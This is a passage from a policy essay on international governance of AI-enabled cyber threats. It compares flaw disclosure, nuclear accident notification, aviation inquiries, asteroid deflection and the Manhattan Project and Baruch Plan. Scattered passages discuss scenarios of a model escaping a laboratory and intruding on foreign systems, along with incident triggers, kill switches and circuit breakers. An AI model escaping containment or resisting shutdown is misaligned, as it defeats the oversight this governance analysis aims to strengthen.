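Telling all member governments about a flaw at once would treat them equally, but it would also inform their intelligence services, some of which collect flaws for their own use. Since 2021, Chinese law has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. The United States has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose or keep a flaw its agencies have found. President Trump ordered an American clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in June, and Anthropic has promised to take part. An international body cannot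 stop governments from learning of flaws at home, but it does not have to report those flaws to 190 more governments.

A safer order follows who can do something useful with the information:

| Moment | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has confirmed the flaw | Whoever maintains the code | Everything, including the proof |
| A patch is nearly ready | Makers of products that contain the code | Which component to replace, and when |
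| The patch is out | National cyber agencies and operators in all countries, at the same hour | What to install or disconnect, and how urgently |
| Operators have had time to act | The public | Technical details and the dates of each step |

If attackers are already using the flaw, operators should hear about it immediately, because secrecy then mainly protects the attackers. The warning should include advice on how operators can protect themselves until there is a patch.

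The last stage should come later for operational technology than for a web browser. The body could base the wait on how many affected machines remain unpatched, instead of using 45 days for everything. But a maker could use an open-ended wait as an excuse to do nothing, so there should still be a final date, perhaps a year after the patch.

The body should also avoid collecting the details of unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole them would have ways into hospitals and power stations around the world, and the break-ins at the European Commission and the Canadian government in autumn 2026 showed how exposed official networks are. For most of its work, the body needs only the maintainer's name, the urgency of the flaw and proof that a report exists.

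Anthropic's ledger shows how to provide that proof. When the company records a flaw, it runs the full description through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from the string to the text, and changing one letter produces a completely different string. Anthropic publishes only the string and a date. When it later releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. An international body could publish the strings itself as they arrive, so that nobody could backdate them.

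### Serving countries without frontier laboratories

A country without its own laboratory can seek access to a frontier model or just to the model's findings, which are easier to get. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic began offering scans by Mythos 5 to business customers, who receive the results but cannot instruct the model directly. This reduces the risk of misuse, but an attacker could still use a scan of someone else's software, so the provider has to check what each customer submits.

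An international body could buy such scans for software that poorer countries depend on. One example is DHIS2, an open-source system in which dozens of mostly poorer countries keep their health statistics. Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious flaw in DHIS2 that could let an intruder send unauthorised commands to its database. A single fix to the shared code can help every ministry that uses the system, provided someone helps each ministry install the new version.

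Countries could nominate software for scanning, and the body could rank the nominations by how many people would suffer if the software failed and whether they have an alternative. Ranking by population alone would repeat Glasswing's bias towards large suppliers and could overlook a small island's only power company because it may serve few people.

A government that suspects a foreign supplier of hiding flaws may want to run its own tests rather than rely on findings alone. Several countries could share a regional testing centre, which could cost less than each testing alone. The centre would need staff who can tell real flaws from false ones, and training them might be a better first investment than access to the newest AI model.

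### What the 1986 nuclear convention requires

Unlike a warning about a flaw, an incident report describes something that has already happened. The closest international precedent for incident reports is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, fallout on workers' shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

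States adopted the convention on 26 September 1986, and it took effect a month later. They could move so quickly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, and because the convention requires little of governments until an accident happens.

The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for safety in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the states that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It then supplies what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and any protective measures, and updates this as events develop. The IAEA passes the information to other states. Every party must name a contact point that can be reached at any hour.

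The convention has large exemptions. It covers reactors of all kinds, including military ones, but leaves accidents with nuclear weapons to voluntary notification. It creates no duty to notify if an accident's effects stay within one country. The government of the country where the accident happened decides whether the effects are serious enough for others to need to know. The text sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify.

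In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant called Mayak, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not produce a notification, but the stations' measurements made it obvious that a release had gone unreported. No such stations exist for AI. If a model escapes from a laboratory and breaks into a foreign company, the company may see an ordinary intrusion and never connect it with the laboratory.

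An AI convention would therefore need a lower threshold. A duty limited to cross-border harm might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, although developers worldwide use Hugging Face. It would be better for the duty to apply whenever a model under test reaches a system it was not supposed to reach, or an AI-assisted intruder gets into operational technology. Neither trigger requires anyone to judge first how serious the consequences are.

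Governments would also need domestic laws that cover companies, since the convention binds states and a company is usually the first to know about an escape. The registry that scientists asked for in October could receive company reports directly. The planned American–Chinese channel would be faster than any registry for an incident that one great power might mistake for an attack by another.

### What aviation investigators add

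The nuclear convention spreads news of an accident but does not establish its causes. Aviation has a separate procedure for finding causes, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them may send a representative. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately.

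Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. They may recommend changes at any time, and the authority that receives a recommendation should say within 90 days what it will do.

| | Nuclear convention | Aviation investigation | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may matter across a border | An accident or serious incident to a civil aircraft | A model's escape, or AI-assisted entry into operational technology |
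| Speed | "Forthwith" | Prompt notice; first report in 30 days | Notice in 24 hours; first report in 30 days |
| Who takes part | The responsible state, affected states, the IAEA | States tied to the flight and the aircraft | The victim's state, the developer's state, an outside technical team |
| Main exemption | Nuclear weapons | Military and other state aircraft | Probably military and intelligence systems |

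Bringing in the developer's country would be especially useful for AI. A victim can describe what an intruder did on its network, but only the developer holds the records of what the model was instructed to do. However, records of a model's behaviour stay with the developer, which could delete them or refuse to hand them over, whereas a crashed aircraft leaves wreckage and a flight recorder in the country that leads the inquiry. An AI agreement would need to require developers to preserve such records from the moment anyone suspects an escape.

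Aviation investigators also have far more practice with ordinary causes than with deliberate harm. When they suspect sabotage, they bring in the security authorities. Many AI incidents will look like crimes at first, so it is probably safest to keep the safety and criminal inquiries separate. Statements made to the safety investigators should not be used as evidence against the person who made them, for the same reason that American pilots report their mistakes to NASA and not to the regulator.

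The annex also does not force a government to publish. The Chinese authorities had still not released a final report more than three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people.

### Leaks, hoarding and late notice

Warnings meant for defenders can leak to attackers. Microsoft gives security companies advance details of its patches so that they can protect their customers. In March 2012, code for triggering a flaw appeared on a Chinese website within days of Microsoft's patch for it. The Italian researcher who had reported the flaw recognised some of the data in the code as his own. Microsoft traced the leak to a Chinese firm in the programme and expelled it.

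A body can prepare for leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of a warning, so that it can trace leaked text to the recipient it came from. It should also watch how often attackers exploit the flaws it has circulated. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 numbered flaws that it credits to Anthropic's work. A much higher rate among circulated flaws, particularly before their patches came out, would suggest that a recipient was passing them on.

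Hoarding is harder to notice. America's National Security Agency used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years and told Microsoft about it only after someone had stolen the agency's tools. A member may be hoarding if it has a large cyber agency but reports only trivial flaws, or if it quietly protects its own networks against a flaw months before anyone announces it. Neither sign proves much alone, since the agency may be incompetent in the first case or lucky in the second.

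AI may make hoarding security flaws less attractive to governments. If models from several companies can find the same flaw, a government that keeps it secret cannot expect to remain the only one that knows about it, and its own hospitals stay exposed in the meantime.

To show where notice came late, the body should publish when the finder confirmed each flaw, when the maintainer learned of it, when the patch came out and when the first known attack took place. For each incident, it should publish when the company first suspected an escape and when it reported it. Average patch times can mislead because they leave out flaws that are still unpatched. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, at a time when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The age of the oldest unpatched flaw is a better measure of delay, and the body should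 publish it every month without naming the software.

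## Deciding who acts on a warning

The owner of a pump controller can install a patch without asking anyone. Other responses to a warning, such as withdrawing an AI model that thousands of companies use or disconnecting a national payment system, affect people who have no say in them. Planetary defence separates such decisions from the warning. IAWN issues the warning, and a different group advises governments on whether to send a spacecraft to push the asteroid aside.

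### How SMPAG prepares a decision it cannot make

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is made up of space agencies. Under its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), the agencies should start planning a mission when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. A 50-year horizon leaves time to send a first spacecraft to examine the asteroid and perhaps fit it with a radio transponder, so that astronomers know its path precisely before engineers design a mission to move it.

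Crossing the threshold only starts planning. SMPAG owns no rockets and cannot order a member to launch one. It had 20 members after Spain joined in October 2025, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), and ESA will chair it until the end of 2027. Its members include Russia, Ukraine, China, Japan, Israel and Pakistan. States at war can probably both belong because membership commits them to so little.

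According to the minutes of that meeting, the plan for action against a credible threat was still a draft eight months after the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, and so was a study of what happens if a mission fails. Ten of the 20 members, including China and Russia, had not named anyone to the legal working group. NASA took part through recorded presentations, a week after much of the US federal government had shut down for lack of a budget. A similarly ordinary problem could stop an AI body from acting if it needed every leading member to be present.

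SMPAG learns most from exercises, which it now thinks have overtaken its separate studies. From August 2024 to May 2025, its members designed missions against an invented asteroid, 2024 PDC25. They found they needed a shared data folder and uniform templates so teams could check one another's calculations. They also decided to involve the legal group's coordinator from the start next time. They will take part in another exercise at a conference in Montreal in May 2027.

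### What the DART mission showed

On 26 September 2022, NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft of about 580 kilograms into the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. NASA chose the pair because telescopes could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the crash.

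The crash shortened the asteroid's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. Debris flying off the surface added to the push, bringing the total momentum delivered to perhaps 3.6 times that of the spacecraft alone, though this figure depends on the asteroid's density, which is uncertain.

The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 2.7 millimetres per second, so a similar push would have to come long before an impact. As a rough rule, a push along an asteroid's direction of travel shifts its position by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time that passes:

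3 × 0.0027 metres per second × 25 years ≈ 6,400 kilometres

That is the Earth's radius, so one such spacecraft would need to strike an asteroid of this size about 25 years before the predicted impact to turn a direct hit into a near miss. An asteroid 60 metres wide has about a sixteenth of the mass, so two years might be enough, although a hard blow could break it apart. In either case, a government may have to pay for a launch while the chance of impact is still only a few per cent.

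NASA tested asteroid deflection on an asteroid that would have hurt nobody if the test had failed. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the closest thing to a test of an AI shutdown, but nobody had planned it as a test, and it cut off users.

### Why nobody has a mandate to deflect an asteroid

Kendal and colleagues argue that no one would have had a clear mandate to authorise a deflection if the danger from 2024 YR4 had persisted. They describe what the public saw in early 2025 as "the activation of a plan to make a plan". The United States, Russia and South Korea are among the countries with relevant capabilities, but no agreement directs any of them to act or specifies whose approval they would need. SMPAG has noted that no country seems willing to take responsibility.

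Consent is difficult to get because an asteroid threatens some countries more than others. Astronomers can usually narrow the possible impact sites to a "risk corridor", a strip that crosses only some countries. A mission that pushes the asteroid too weakly may move the impact from one country in the corridor to another. SMPAG's lawyers call shifting the risk like this "extremely problematic". A government at one end of the corridor might demand a launch that a government at the other end would try to prevent.

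The law on damages also discourages action. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a deflected asteroid, but a state that doesn't act owes nothing. Kendal and colleagues suggest borrowing from good Samaritan laws, which protect people who attempt a genuine rescue. They also suggest that SMPAG's members could adopt a detailed mission plan by consensus and then share the liability, though they doubt that current law would support this.

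Nuclear explosives pose an even harder problem because they may be the only option against an object found late or wider than 2 kilometres, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. The paper suggests that the UN Security Council could grant a single exception under criteria agreed beforehand. Without an arrangement like this, a country in the asteroid's path that distrusts its neighbours will probably act alone.

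Governments could probably improvise an answer to most of this with ten years' notice, but they may have only a weekend to respond to an AI-assisted attack on water or power. AI threats also raise a similar liability problem. A developer that withdraws a model, or a ministry that orders a waterworks offline, visibly harms its own customers or citizens, whereas one that waits can blame the attacker. An AI agreement should therefore protect those who follow an agreed procedure in good faith.

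### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the American astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that a system for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. Many more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it, so a malicious government would have many it could redirect. Very large impacts are also extremely rare, while misuse within a century is at least conceivable. They concluded that governments should search for asteroids but not build a deflection system until they needed one.

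The worry that asteroid deflection could be used as a weapon goes back at least to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, according to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis for the charity Founders Pledge (an SSSB is a small solar system body). The analysis gives several reasons to worry less. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth, or at one country on it, is much harder than deflecting one, because a defender can send it anywhere else. The weapon would be slow, visible and usable only once, and the victim could push the asteroid away again. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, estimated that an attack would take months at best, by which time the quarrel behind it might be over. A state able to mount such an attack could build cheaper weapons of mass destruction.

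These replies are convincing for now. Some smaller dangers remain, such as intruders taking control of a real deflection mission and disabling it. Kendal and colleagues add that the rockets and payloads for a mission like DART resemble anti-satellite weapons, so rivals may distrust the equipment even if nobody aims an asteroid.

The replies are much less reassuring about a power to switch off AI models. It works within minutes, hits exactly the chosen target and can be used again the next day. A government could use it to cripple a foreign competitor or cut off an opponent's hospitals, and call this a safety measure. A criminal who stole the controls could do the same for ransom. Such a switch could do more damage as waterworks and hospitals come to depend more heavily on a few models.

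### Four decisions in an AI emergency

Suppose that on a Saturday, intruders use AI tools to change the settings of water pumps in Portugal, Kenya and Canada. An American company runs the model, and the intruders have rented computers in a fourth country. Someone would have to make four decisions before Monday.

| Decision | Who can make it now | What to settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an international emergency | Each government for itself; no one worldwide | A trigger, a named officer and a deputy |
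| Restrict the model | The developer; the US government; the European Commission for the EU market | Who may ask, on what evidence, and which defenders keep access |
| Switch the pumps to manual control | The operator; in some countries also the government | Which sites to staff first, and for how long |
| Inform the public | Every government, company and operator separately | One shared list of confirmed facts, with local advice from national agencies |

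The World Health Organization's director-general can declare an international health emergency, and did so for COVID-19 in January 2020. Governments then responded in different ways because the declaration did not require any particular action. A declaration of an AI emergency would be more useful if it started measures that members had already accepted, such as opening a shared telephone line and calling in staff. An urgent warning to operators could trigger the declaration automatically.

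The three victims have the least power when it comes to restricting the model. The US government showed in June that it can force a withdrawal. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. Kenya can only ask, so it needs a prior agreement that the developer will answer a request from any member's cyber agency within, say, two hours, even if the answer is no. If the intruders run an open-weight model on machines they control, no one can withdraw it, and the best remaining step may be to get the rented computers disconnected.

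Operators should keep manual control because they know what happens when a valve closes. When intruders cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015, staff drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. This worked because the breakers could still be operated by hand and the companies had staff who knew how to do it. A newer plant may have neither, so an international body should check for both before advising the plant to disconnect.

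Central bodies can also cause outages by staying silent for too long. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, some English hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough.

### Agreeing on triggers and shutdown tools

Most of these decisions would go faster if the people involved agreed in advance what would trigger them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, recommends that governments give AI security institutes formal duties in a crisis, beyond testing and advice. Emergency powers would start automatically under conditions set out in advance. They would let officials demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and call on foreign counterparts. Teams of experts from allied institutes would help diagnose the problem across borders.

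The paper distinguishes between a circuit breaker and a kill switch. A circuit breaker stops a model when it is about to produce a particular kind of dangerous output, such as the missing step in a biological attack. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. For infrastructure, a circuit breaker is usually better, because defenders may be using the same model to find and patch the flaw. A sensible order would be to block the attackers' accounts first, then the dangerous function, and only then the model. A list of hospitals, utilities and repair teams would keep access for as long as possible.

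Agreed triggers also help because people hold back when they do not know what others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When the players did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers' safety policies contain triggers, but these mostly govern a company's own releases. No single body has authority over all the laboratories, cloud providers, utilities and government agencies.

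Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would describe scenarios, and each organisation would file what it would do, at what point and with what resources. The authority would then compare the plans to look for gaps, such as four waterworks all counting on the same emergency engineers. Organisations might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. The registry is untested. The collected plans would interest attackers, so the authority would have to restrict who could read them. A bond could also lead companies to make their plans as vague as the authority would accept.

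### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much before something goes badly wrong, because the United States and China are competing for advantage and other countries fear losing access to the technology. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, as with the nuclear agreements after Chernobyl and the banking rules after 2008. They call preparing for such a crisis a second-best approach.

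The paper's own cases show that crises do not reliably lead to lasting agreement. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and perhaps several times as many in fact, yet it produced few lasting arrangements for handling the next threat that crosses borders. WannaCry changed British arrangements much more than international ones. The paper concludes from such cases that a crisis leads to lasting agreement most easily when the problem is undeniable, all major powers suffer equally, experts in the field already have standing, and institutions for coordination exist.

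An AI-assisted attack on pumps in three countries would meet one of these conditions fairly well, since people generally listen to water engineers and cyber specialists. It would fail the others because the harm would be uneven, governments would argue about who was responsible, and no worldwide body would be ready to coordinate. The aftermath might look more like that of COVID-19 than that of the banking crisis.

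States have also reached agreements without a fresh disaster. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, although the Cuban missile crisis five years earlier had frightened both superpowers. Chatham House's main example of a treaty text prepared in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. Negotiators had the draft ready for years and used it once enough governments supported it, without a sudden catastrophe to prompt them. Since the paper appeared in March 2026, the Finnish and Norwegian declaration and the Paris Call have followed a series of break-ins that fell short of a disaster. Those texts are voluntary, so they are evidence only that smaller shocks can lead to more limited agreements.

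Waiting for a crisis would hurt people, and it would also lead to hurried rules that favour those already involved in the negotiations. Poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis, though it had affected them too. Governments that expect a crisis and those that hope to avoid one should both prepare draft texts, telephone numbers and named officers now. They differ only on whether to press for binding promises in the meantime, which has little downside even if it fails.

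### Limits on emergency powers

Governments often find new uses for emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 13 November 2015. Within weeks, it had used the emergency powers to put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest before the UN climate summit in Paris. The state of emergency lasted almost two years. A power to restrict AI models, created to stop attacks, could likewise be used to block a tool that journalists or opposition parties use.

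Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits, public scrutiny and strict transparency. Australia's critical infrastructure law is a useful example of how to write such limits down. It lets the government step in during a serious cyber incident if the operator cannot or will not deal with it. The responsible minister needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister for the most intrusive step, in which a government agency itself acts on the operator's computers. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days.

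An international arrangement could add a few rules. The officer who declares an emergency should not also control the switch. Every order should name the model or function it covers and expire within days unless a second institute confirms the evidence. The developer should be able to appeal while complying. Once the danger has passed, the body should publish its reasons for the order, leaving out details that would help another attacker. These rules would not stop a powerful government from acting under its own law, but they would make abuse easier to recognise.

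### Finding out that no one is in charge

A plan can make someone responsible on paper and still leave people unsure who is in charge during an attack. Britain's health department had a plan for cyberattacks before WannaCry, but the National Audit Office found that the health service had never rehearsed for a national one, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. A rehearsal could have revealed this before the attack.

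An exercise for AI could use the Saturday attack on the pumps as its scenario. The players should be the people who would respond to a real warning: the duty officers of three cyber agencies, a developer's security team, a cloud provider, water engineers, press officers and lawyers. The organisers would release the evidence in pieces, some of it wrong, and record who made each of the four decisions, when, and under what legal power.

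If, during the exercise, the Portuguese agency waits for the developer while the developer waits for a request from Washington, no one is in charge of restricting the model. If two governments declare an emergency based on different evidence, too many people have the authority to declare one. A player who says "we would consult our partners" should have to phone one of them and ask for a decision. The organisers should also tell the operator to keep the pumps on manual control for a week, because plans often assume that manual control will last only a few hours and that the same six engineers can handle it.

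Halfway through the exercise, the organisers should remove the best-prepared agency, to simulate an absence caused by a budget dispute or a holiday, and check whether its deputy has the passwords and authority to continue. Afterwards, they should assign each decision that nobody made to a named office and set a deadline for that office to obtain any legal power it lacks. They should repeat the exercise with different players once the deadlines have passed.

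## Deciding who builds the technology, with lessons from the Manhattan Project

In the exercise with the water pumps, three governments have to deal with a model that none of them helped build. Governments could avoid this position by deciding earlier who builds the most dangerous technology. One state can build it in secret, or several states can build it in a joint laboratory. They can also create an international authority that owns the dangerous steps, or licenses others to carry them out, and leaves everything else to companies and national governments.

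Nuclear physics offers an example of each. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and then proposed an international authority to take over the technology. European states founded CERN, a shared physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954.

### A secret programme with one goal

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with Britain as a junior partner. The state paid for it, and the army ran it under General Leslie Groves solely to build the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates its start to October 1941. Its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, less than four years later.

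The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) converts this to $24 billion in today's money. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, instead measure the cost as a share of the economy, about 0.4 per cent a year, which would now be $100 billion a year. That share probably fits only the peak year, since spending $2 billion over four years in an economy of roughly $200 billion averages 0.25 per cent a year. Even so, a politician who wants an AI programme "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" might mean $24 billion altogether or several times as much every year.

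Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to the huge factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. Only a small share went to Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs.

The American public didn't know about the project, but the Soviet Union did, through informants who included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the army then revealed more by releasing an official account, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Groves wanted to justify the expense and show scientists what they could discuss, and he thought the report would hardly help Soviet engineers. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves removed the first edition's mention of an unforeseen "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers noticed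 the change by comparing the two. Attackers now compare versions of a program before and after a patch in much the same way.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even an AI laboratory guarded as well as Los Alamos. If the laboratory's managers postponed safety work until they were about to succeed, they would have very little time to do it.

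Secrecy would also make infrastructure harder to protect. If a secret programme found a flaw in a common pump controller, its managers could not warn waterworks without revealing some of the programme's capabilities. The National Security Agency's long silence about the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited suggests that they would keep quiet.

### The scientists' warnings

Some scientists wanted negotiations to begin before the bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Neither took his advice. In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could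 not monopolise the raw materials.

The best-known warning came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (11 June 1945) is usually called the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck. The committee expected the bomb to remain a secret American weapon for a few years at most, because scientists abroad knew the basic physics. It predicted that, without effective international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the weapon.

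The committee therefore opposed an unannounced attack on Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, it thought an agreement would be easier to reach if the United States first demonstrated the bomb over an uninhabited area. It added that America would be especially vulnerable in a nuclear war because its people and industry were concentrated in a few large cities. Franck took the report to Washington the next day but did not get to see the secretary of war. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* relates that the government's panel of scientific advisers disagreed, concluding that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender.

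The scientists were right about the timing. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. An American war plan of the period had assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. But the early warnings contained little that a government could have put into a treaty. Bohr's memorandum, for example, did not explain how to verify an agreement or what to do with existing factories.

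### Why inspection alone seemed hopeless

In March 1946, five consultants delivered a detailed plan requested by a committee that the US secretary of state had set up under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the consultants, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, was their physicist. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

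The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and use inspectors to check compliance. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so a country that ran its own plants under such a treaty could start making bombs whenever it decided to. Its neighbours would know this, and their fear that it might cheat would give them a reason to cheat first.

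*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also gives practical reasons. Inspectors would have to watch every route from the mine to the weapon and understand each plant as well as its operators did. They could not look for a process they had never heard of. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. So many foreigners asking about industrial secrets would annoy Americans as much as anyone. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take the job, because it would be mostly auditing and looking for bad faith.

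They still wanted inspections, but of far fewer activities. Under their plan, the United Nations would create an Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and the plants that made explosive material. Countries could keep their power stations and most of their research, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to guess why a government was running an enrichment plant, because any such plant outside the Authority would be a violation. The Authority would also do its own research, which would attract better staff and help them recognise new methods of cheating.

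The plan had weaknesses. The Authority's plants would be spread across several countries so that each side would have some within reach if the arrangement collapsed. This was meant to reassure governments, but it also gave each of them plants to seize. The consultants also relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but making such fuel later proved technically impossible. They said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

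### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private industry. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also added demands for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and for a rule that no country could veto it. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave no time for a long discussion. These two demands dominated the debate.

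Several prominent Americans thought the veto hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, even by going to war. A vote in the Security Council would not make war with a great power any less dangerous. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

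Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet answer five days later, proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Gromyko wanted to discuss enforcement only after the treaty had taken effect. In July he said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

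| | Consultants' plan, March 1946 | Baruch's plan, 14 June | Gromyko's plan, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea | An international authority owns the dangerous activities | The same, with a larger role for private industry | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end | Once the control system works | Within three months |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties, no veto | National laws; Security Council action, subject to veto |

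Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show why the Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. In October one of the delegation's scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned his superiors that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Joseph Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The proposal may have been mainly for show. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides in October that his country was not interested in the American proposals and wanted no outside interference or control.

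On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's main recommendations, by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better negotiators or clearer policy would have changed the result.

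One cause was the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium supplies and factories early, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, since it would disarm the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Because only the United States had bombs, it was very hard to find an order that left neither side exposed in the meantime.

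Soviet secrecy made this worse. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed bombing targets, which American planners had great difficulty choosing because they knew so little about the Soviet Union. Some Americans openly favoured a preventive attack. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept Baruch's plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Stalin therefore had a military reason to keep inspectors out, besides wanting to control what his own people learned.

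The American monopoly weakened support for the plan in Washington. The United States was rapidly shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many officials also expected the country to stay ahead for years. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium ore and the technology to use poor ore. By the middle of 1946 the administration had largely given up hope of agreement and was negotiating partly so that Moscow would get the blame.

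Growing distrust hurt the plan, but it was probably not decisive. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. If Gromyko was right, a fairer order of steps would not have saved the plan. In October 1946, Baruch's aide similarly judged that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

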